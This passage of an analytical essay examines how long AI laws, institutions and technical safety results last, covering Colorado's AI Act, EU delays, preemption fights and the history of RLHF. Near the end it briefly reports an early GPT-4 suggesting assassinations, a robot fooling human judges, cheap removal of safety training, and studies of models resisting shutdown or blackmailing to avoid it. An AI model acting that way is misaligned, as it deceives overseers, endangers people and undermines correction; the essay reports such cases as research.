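Chip export rules, for example, get constant attention from people with money at stake. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026 the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes them, policy will have reversed in about a year under the same president.

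AI rules are also easy to bargain over. Legislators can change a law without repealing it by raising a compute threshold, lengthening a reporting deadline or exempting companies below a certain revenue. Freitas-Groff saw signs that policies with more room for this kind of adjustment were less likely to last. His records count a policy as in force if some version of it is, so they could miss much of the loss when a legislature keeps a law but weakens it.

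Foster's model is less encouraging for AI safety than the cannabis case suggests. It holds the opponents' starting strength fixed, but AI companies are getting richer for reasons largely unrelated to safety rules. Such rules protect the general public, which doesn't lobby as an industry does. Some rules could still create defenders. A law requiring yearly outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act would, gives audit firms a reason to fight for it, while a duty to send reports to the Commerce Department gives almost nobody a stake in keeping it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but it is too new for anyone to know whether they will defend existing rules under pressure.

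*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) concludes from a handful of AI measures in several countries that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". In its cases, a statutory right to challenge a decision took longer to establish than one created by an administrative act, but it was durable, while the administrative right could be revoked. This is sensible advice for people drafting measures, but form can't decide everything, because the same comparison includes executive rules on making AI use visible that persisted across administrations. A few cases also can't show how much of a protection's durability comes from the statute itself and how much from the strength of the people who got it passed.

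Over the short timescale that Lintz urged, laws look better than the 40 points suggest, because the gap between winning and losing is widest in the first years, before the losing side has had another chance. For executive orders, the most relevant figure is the average 11% chance of revocation in the next term. The risk is much higher for an AI order that the other party has promised to repeal.

No study has followed AI measures as a group, and the oldest of them are only a few years old. The counts of executive orders include only formal revocations, so they miss policy drift. They also lack a counterfactual, because nobody has estimated how often another president would have issued the same order. Nobody has tracked a sample of published safety methods over time, as Freitas-Groff did with referendums, so there is no figure for premise 2, that technical results persist, to compare with his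 40 points. He has no comparable estimate for corporate policies either, but he guesses that they are less durable than laws, which would fit Anthropic's pledge to pause, which lasted 29 months.

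## Amended AI statutes and long-lived institutions

Opponents of a statute need a majority in the legislature that passed it to repeal it. They can often get much of what they want more easily by weakening the statute before anyone has to obey it. Legislators usually give companies a year or more to prepare for a new law. During that time, companies can estimate its costs, but the law has no beneficiaries yet who would miss it. Colorado and the European Union both passed broad AI statutes in 2024 and changed them in 2026, weeks or days before major duties were due to start.

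### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law on 17 May 2024. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Developers of these systems and the companies that used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law dealt with unfair treatment, not catastrophe, but it was the first broad AI statute in any US state, so its history is a useful test of how well such laws last.

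The duties were to start on 1 February 2026. When Polis signed the law, he publicly asked the legislature to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Legislators could not agree on changes, and after a special session in August 2025 the start moved to 30 June 2026 (Cahill, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). In autumn 2025 Polis convened a working group, which published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

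Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, claiming, among other things, that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok tells people. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law made developers discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had asked for the order together.

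Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act had lasted three days short of two years, and its duties had never taken effect.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme, impact assessments, yearly reviews | Deployers | Dropped |
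| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | All systems meant to interact with consumers | Only where a system influences an important decision |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Review by a human after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | Kept, if "commercially reasonable" |
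| Documentation from developers to deployers | Yes | Kept |

The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is stricter than the old law in places. A human reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the system, and not simply default to its output. Legislators also removed an exemption for small businesses and a safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised risk framework such as NIST's, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

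People disagree about whether Colorado retreated. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC has the better case on prevention. The 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination before anyone was harmed. Under the new law, people who have been turned down mostly have to pursue the matter themselves, though with better tools than they had before 2024.

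The working group published its framework three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it largely intact, so the lawsuit can't explain what the new law contains. But the suit and the approaching deadline may well have pushed legislators to agree after two years of deadlock. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), also attributed the effort to replace the original law partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

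The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may not begin until some time after that. The attorney general had to write rules first and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Under the April agreement, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general will not enforce the law until two weeks after a judge has ruled on that request. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026) reported in August that enforcement of the new law was on hold for this reason.

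Colorado's law would probably count as having survived in Freitas-Groff's referendum data, because a version of it remains, but a supporter of the 2024 act would say that more than half of it was lost.

### The EU's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were to follow on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules.

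The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery and toys. Legislators also used the law to tighten the act, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

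The amendments did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for these models are the most important part of the act for catastrophic risk, because they require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

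In both Colorado and the EU, legislators changed duties that companies did not yet have to follow. The EU's general-purpose rules had already been in effect for a year when the amending law passed, and they remained in place. These two cases are weak evidence that an early start protects a rule, because legislators tend to give the most contested duties the latest start dates, and opponents would have attacked those duties anyway. But an early start could plausibly help, because companies that have already paid to comply gain less from a repeal, and some will not want competitors to be spared the same expense.

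A postponement is a partial loss even if the duty eventually starts. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, sixteen months is a large part of the law's useful life. The postponement also gives opponents sixteen more months to seek another delay.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws with a federal statute. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

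Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, telling the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some funding from a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a review identifying such laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

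A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The Colorado case was apparently the government's first attempt (Brenner, 2026, *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). Because Colorado replaced its law before any judge ruled on these claims, the case has set no precedent for other states.

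On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the FTC used as its example, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The statement would not bind anyone, and EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC has no power to override state laws.

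The clearest court decision so far came in a private suit. Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which means generating a realistic nude image of someone from a clothed one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect on 1 August. A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed, and a court could still rule that the ban unlawfully restricts speech.

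By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state AI laws. California's SB 53 and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment (listed by AI Law Tracker) have been in force since January. Minnesota's ban took effect in August. The first duties under Connecticut's new law took effect on 1 October, including a requirement that employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved. The governor signed that law despite a technology trade group's request for a veto. New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's new law are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

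The order has not stopped states from passing more laws either. In the same session that it cut back the 2024 act, Colorado's legislature regulated chatbots that talk to minors and restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy, according to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Resistance has come from both parties. Republican-led Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to leave state AI laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

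The federal campaign has probably had some effect through pressure, as in Colorado, and it may have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills. It has been a weak legal threat, and it rests on an executive order, so the next president can end it in a day. A federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act is a much greater threat to state laws, depending on how Congress words the preemption clause.

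### How long agencies and international bodies last

AI laws are too new to show what happens over decades, but researchers have studied older institutions over such periods. In an early and influential study, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) found that 148 of 175 US agencies that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002) reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He found that 62% of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by 1997. Part of the difference comes from how the two researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency founded and closed in between. Many of his agencies had also survived their early years, when the risk of termination may be higher, before his first date, 1923. For a young body such as the US center for AI testing,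 Lewis's figure is the better guide.

Lewis also found that political turnover was a main cause of termination, with agencies in more danger when opponents of the politicians who had created them took power. In a later study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), he found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president's control lasted longer. Commerce's AI institute was given no such insulation but still survived one change of the party in power.

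The 62% figure may overstate the loss, because governments often close an agency and give its work to another. A government can also take away an agency's work without closing it, which the figure would miss. Any count of agencies depends on how the researcher classifies reorganised bodies such as the AI Safety Institute.

*Death of International Organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), identified outside shocks such as wars as a leading cause. It also found that organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a centralised structure. The network of AI safety institutes has all three weaknesses to some degree.

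Many surviving bodies accomplish little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined international economic organisations and classed only about half as fully alive. Roughly one in ten was dead, and nearly four in ten were what she called zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. If AI bodies follow the same pattern, they are more likely to become zombies than to be abolished.

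### The Montreal Protocol and New START

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted. The UN's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

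Any party can leave the treaty after a few years by giving a year's notice, so legal force alone doesn't explain this record. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, stresses the treaty's ban on trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers, which gave members more reason to remain. Richer countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the transition in poorer ones, whose governments would lose that money if they left.

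The negotiators also made the treaty easy to tighten. The parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds all of them without further ratification. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, but by 1992 the parties had moved to a complete phase-out by 1996. Chemical companies, meanwhile, had invested in substitutes and would have lost money if CFCs had come back.

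Governments have also been able to detect cheating. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used air samples to show that someone was emitting a banned chemical again. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after the authorities there acted.

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended on 5 February 2026. The two countries' presidents had signed it in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Its term was ten years, with one extension of up to five allowed, which both governments used in 2021. To continue the limits after that, they would have had to negotiate a new agreement, and a new treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate.

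The treaty had lost much of its effect before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would keep to the limits. Because the treaty had only two parties, one government's decision was enough to stop the inspections. Giving up missiles saved each side some money, but no industry or third country had a direct stake in keeping the treaty going, whereas the makers of CFC substitutes had such a stake in the Montreal Protocol.

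An expiry date made the treaty easier to end, but leaving it out would not have guaranteed the treaty's survival. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration on intermediate-range missiles in the same year as the Montreal Protocol, and the US withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations. The subject matter was probably more important than the drafting. Countries could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost and with little loss of military power. An agreement to limit frontier AI would be more like New START, because governments see the technology as a source of power and nobody has a substitute for it. It could still use trade restrictions like Montreal's, for example by denying advanced chips to countries that don't join.

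### Policy drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, described policy drift in social programmes that stayed formally intact while the risks people faced changed. Drift appeals to opponents of a law because they only have to prevent a vote to update it, rather than win a vote themselves.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban or restrict dangerous chemicals. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of reducing a risk, and the court found that the EPA had not shown that a ban met this requirement.

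After that ruling, the EPA banned no other existing chemical under this power while the "least burdensome" test remained. The US Government Accountability Office (2005), in *Chemical Regulation*, counted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals that the agency had ever restricted in this way. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and it had required companies to test fewer than 200 of them. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, after a quarter of a century in which the safety statute's central power had hardly any effect.

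AI laws are vulnerable to the same problem. Officials who must prove a model is dangerous before they can act may face a burden like the EPA's, against companies that know far more about their own products. The verifier's test in the FRONTIER Act, which weighs a model's expected benefits against catastrophic risk, would give company lawyers plenty to dispute. Understaffing can also cause drift. For the first year of its new AI law, Colorado gave its law department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

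### What legal form protects

A statute mainly protects a policy against one hostile person in office. Trump ended the duty to report on frontier models in a day, but he couldn't do the same to SB 53. Colorado's legislature took two years to agree on what should replace its AI act. Opponents who need a majority usually have to compromise, which is one reason Coloradans kept the right to human review. The delay also gives supporters time to organise. None of this helps if the supporters have become a minority. A legislature that has changed its mind can act fast, as Colorado's did in under two weeks.

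Legal form does much less to protect a policy's effect. Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's 2024 act, so his agreement with one company, xAI, was enough to suspend it for everyone. If legislators had also let the people affected sue, xAI would have needed a judge's ruling. An early start date, money for enforcement and a way to update the rules would be similarly useful. But each of these provisions makes a bill harder to pass, so advocates may have to give up some of them to get a statute at all.

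## How technical results accumulate and how they can be lost

A law can lose its effect if people stop enforcing, funding or updating it, but a published research result seems to need no such upkeep. Anyone can use the method without permission from its inventors or a government, and one team's use leaves no less for others. Researchers can also build the method into their own work, which others then extend, so it may become more valuable long after its inventors have stopped working on it.

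That is the strongest case for premise 2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, supports the premise about as well as any safety method could.

### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody normally has to write down what earns reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn the reward from people's choices instead. A contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, while a second network learned to behave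 in ways that the reward model scored highly. Contractors kept comparing new clips during training, which stopped the second network from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a total score *R*. It predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a person chooses clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 scores one point more, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%.

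"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their time, even though it was unclear how anyone could have written a reward for that by hand. In the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

Much of Christiano and colleagues' method was old. Bradley and Terry had published the formula in 1952, and chess ratings work in a similar way. Wilson and colleagues had proposed comparing short stretches of behaviour in 2012, though they tested the idea only with simulated answers. Akrour and colleagues had learned rewards from preferences in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues also took their learning algorithms, robot simulator and Atari test environment from others. Their contribution was making the approach work with deep neural networks on much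 harder tasks.

### From video clips to chatbots

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in 2018 by adding human demonstrations, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes. They first trained the system on the demonstrations, then treated each demonstration as better than anything the system did itself.

In 2019 OpenAI applied preference learning to text. People now compared passages written by the language model GPT-2, and the reward model scored each passage together with its prompt. OpenAI kept the comparisons and the separate reward model, but used a newer learning algorithm, PPO, and added a penalty that kept the trained model close to the original. One task, making text more descriptive, had only about 5,000 human labels, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). In 2020 OpenAI used the same approach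 to improve summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Contractors wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking supplied pairs of answers for the 1952 formula. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a mass-market product it had trained in a similar way, about five years after the method's inventors tested it on robots and video games.

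### AI feedback and training in 2026

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. In December 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which used a model instead of people to judge harmfulness. They gave the model written principles, asked it which of two answers fitted them better, and trained a reward model on its choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness. Apart from an earlier stage in which the model criticised and rewrote its own answers, the main change was who supplied the labels.

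Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the comparisons but removed the separate reward model. In their method, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related formula, in which π(τ) is the probability that the system produces behaviour τ:

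P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = π(τ₁)^α / (π(τ₁)^α + π(τ₂)^α)

If R is set to α log π(τ), this is exactly the formula from 2017.

By 2025 developers were also relying on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model R1 for correct answers to these tasks, but for more general requests it still used reward models trained on preferences. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself produces training data for later versions, partly by ranking possible answers.

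In 2026, developers still train models to learn goals from comparisons, although an AI system now makes some of those comparisons. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a leading model's training depends on this method, because companies publish few details.

This is a real case of accumulation, but a favourable one. Companies had a commercial reason to maintain RLHF, which many safety methods lack.

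### Code that stopped running

OpenAI released the code for its 2019 work on text. When a team at Hugging Face tried to run it in 2023, it worked only with eight V100 chips of 32 gigabytes each, a combination the team found on just one type of Amazon cloud machine. The code depended on an old version of the TensorFlow library that was incompatible with the software for newer Nvidia chips, and it ran out of memory on smaller machines. Some of OpenAI's data was also missing or corrupt, so the team substituted similar datasets.

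After four years, the length of one presidential term, a leading company's code was close to unusable. The paper was as readable as ever.

The team had to work out many small choices in the old code to write a new version whose learning curves nearly matched the original's. For example, OpenAI's program kept generating text past the model's own end marker until it reached a fixed length. It also divided the model's raw scores by a "temperature" setting before calculating probabilities. When the team left out this step in an informal test, the model drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024), a conference version of the work, shows how to replicate the old program in the newer frameworks PyTorch and JAX.

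The rebuild was easier because there was still a machine that could run the original program, so the team could compare the two versions. Without one, the team could have checked its version only against the published results.

OpenAI's 2022 method for following instructions was harder to reproduce. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) instead set out to reproduce OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, and they describe their work as the first open reproduction of how the earlier results changed with model size. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, attributes the difficulty partly to subtle details that can make training unstable, and partly to long training times and answers that are hard to evaluate. Volunteers have also written new code for the 2017 method. *DIY RLHF*, a LessWrong post, provides a complete version for the Atari games.

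These repairs suggest that when a method's code decays, the method can usually be recovered later, but only if someone knows how to fix the code and wants the method enough to do the work.

### Skills that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, and they mostly pass it on by working together. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building nuclear weapons depends on it too. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the skills, they argued, anyone who wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them. This challenged the assumption of many experts that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons because the physics is public.

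The physicists who founded the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much skill they would need. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical engineering.

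*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), a collection that includes the 1995 study, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement to decide when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook but could not get the knowledge onto paper.

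The spread of the atomic bomb is another test of whether documents are enough to pass on technical knowledge. If they were, countries that had them should have built the bomb much faster than the Americans did.

| Country | What its designers started with | Development to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear physics | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A diagram and detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945–1949 |
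| United Kingdom | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947–1952 |
| China | Some Soviet training and shredded notes on implosion | About 1955–1964 |

The Soviet team tried to copy the American atomic bomb design, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, reported that his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British also tried to copy it, but they could not stop the explosive parts from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials believed that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it.

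The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because every country in the table also had to produce uranium or plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also did so faster than the Americans had. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But people inside the laboratories who opposed testing also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, and every programme with a well-documented history ran into the same practical difficulties.

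AI researchers can copy software almost for free, so they should lose less than bomb designers when experts leave. But they can still lose what those experts learned from experience. *Delve into PPO* describes the expensive trial and error needed to get RLHF to work on large language models. Someone who has already trained such models knows which failures to expect, and may never have written that down.

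New people keep learning a method that is in daily use, so companies are unlikely to lose the skills for RLHF while they still train models on comparisons. A safety technique that only three people have ever used is much easier to lose. If they change jobs, a successor may find that the paper is clear but the code is broken and nobody is left to explain it.

Technical skill is harder to share and preserve than published results. An expert who works for one team has less time for another, and someone has to keep paying the salary. When the US center for AI testing loses staff because of a political decision, the government may lose technical skill even if every method the center used is public. The argument that technical results accumulate is therefore strongest for papers, because working code needs maintenance and skill depends on institutions that can lose their funding much as a policy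 can.

### When a harmful result lasts

The permanence of a technical result is an advantage only if the result does good. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that alignment work also makes AI systems more useful. For example, RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers might pay more for it and OpenAI could spend more on training its successors. Competitors may also respond. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its attention to AI products.

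Safety research does harm on balance if it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it improves the safeguards against them. Research can speed up capabilities even when it isn't meant to make models stronger. One team that helped models handle longer texts wrote that its work would have been impossible without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to build stronger systems.

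Alignment work can also mislead people about how safe a system is. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A method that works on today's models may likewise persuade governments that later models need no regulation.

Even when people understand the risk accurately, making a system safer may leave the public worse off. A company won't release a system so unreliable that it would ruin the company. If researchers make the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become profitable while the public still bears most of the remaining danger. Guest and colleagues call this a "dangerous valley" because the public would be safer if the system were either much worse or much better. If a dictatorship controls an AI system, making the system more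 obedient only helps the dictatorship.

RLHF can serve very different aims, because the reward model learns whatever preferences its trainers give it. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. A tester of that early version found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it named leaders in the field and suggested assassinating them. Another round of RLHF taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release the early version.

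Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be highly beneficial if institutions deal with these problems. Their forecast is for well-chosen projects and doesn't show that RLHF has done more good than harm so far. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 work, defended RLHF's record more directly in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that simpler techniques could have delivered most of the commercial benefit, and that companies would have adopted something like RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could make progress on harder alignment problems.

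Christiano has an obvious stake in the answer, but his argument is reasonable. It also weakens RLHF as an example of the value of technical work. If others would soon have developed the method, its inventors deserve less blame for the investment that followed and less credit for the safety it brought. The benefit then depends mainly on what researchers did with the extra time, which nobody has measured.

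Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Such erosion gives little protection against a released AI model, because the weights are the finished product. Someone with a diagram of a bomb still needs years to build one, while anyone with a model's weights can make a copy that runs. By 2023 it took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers to remove most of the safety training from a language model whose weights were available. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can still correct or withdraw its model.

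Guest and colleagues suggest that when research could also speed up dangerous capabilities, institutions consider sharing the findings only with people who work on safeguards. They admit that this would often be a bad idea, because secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes or build on the work. Researchers also have to choose secrecy before they publish, when they know least about how others will use the result.

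## Alignment techniques that lose their use when models change

Every alignment technique rests on assumptions about a system's architecture, how developers train it, or how it behaves. When an assumption fails, the technique can become obsolete even if everything in the original paper is still true. Working code and experienced staff can't keep a technique useful once developers stop building the kind of system it suits.

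Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2025 that whole research programmes have become less useful in this way, writing that past safety agendas had centred on challenges with limited resemblance to today's main ones. He was arguing for putting more effort into institutions and less into technical alignment. If he is right, premise 2 is doubtful, because later researchers can't build much on answers to the wrong questions. Casper lists four agendas as examples but doesn't discuss their contents. The two oldest set out their problems clearly enough to compare with the situation in 2026.

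### Two old lists of problems

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described the research agenda of MIRI, which then still worked on technical alignment. They asked what people would need to understand before they could trust a machine smarter than themselves. Nobody knew how engineers would build such a machine, so Soares and Fallenstein chose basic problems that almost any design would face and studied them using mathematics and formal logic.

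Three of their six topics have little to do with how developers make AI systems safer today. One was how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. The best existing theory treated the learner as sitting outside its environment and receiving one bit of data at a time. Another was decision theory. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Ordinary causal reasoning recommends betrayal because neither program can influence the other, but the copy is certain to make the same choice, so both do worse than if they had cooperated. They also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, which arises when someone has the full plans of a complicated machine but hasn't had time to work out what it will do.

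Nobody has shown that these questions are mistaken. But developers now train large networks on text and feedback, and they don't normally write down a decision theory or a rule for assigning probabilities to logical statements. Interpretability researchers do face a practical version of one problem from the work on learning when they look for a concept such as "harmful intent" inside a network. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to locate a familiar thing, such as diamond, in a machine's own model of the world, which might not describe things in terms of atoms.

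The other half of the agenda has lasted better. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein described a toy version, in which the designer has to find preferences that make a machine shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Researchers now study such behaviour in real models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which published the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, has investigated why some models resist shutdown. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the company's test of whether a model will blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Work on value learning, or how a machine could learn what people want, is now a routine part of training.

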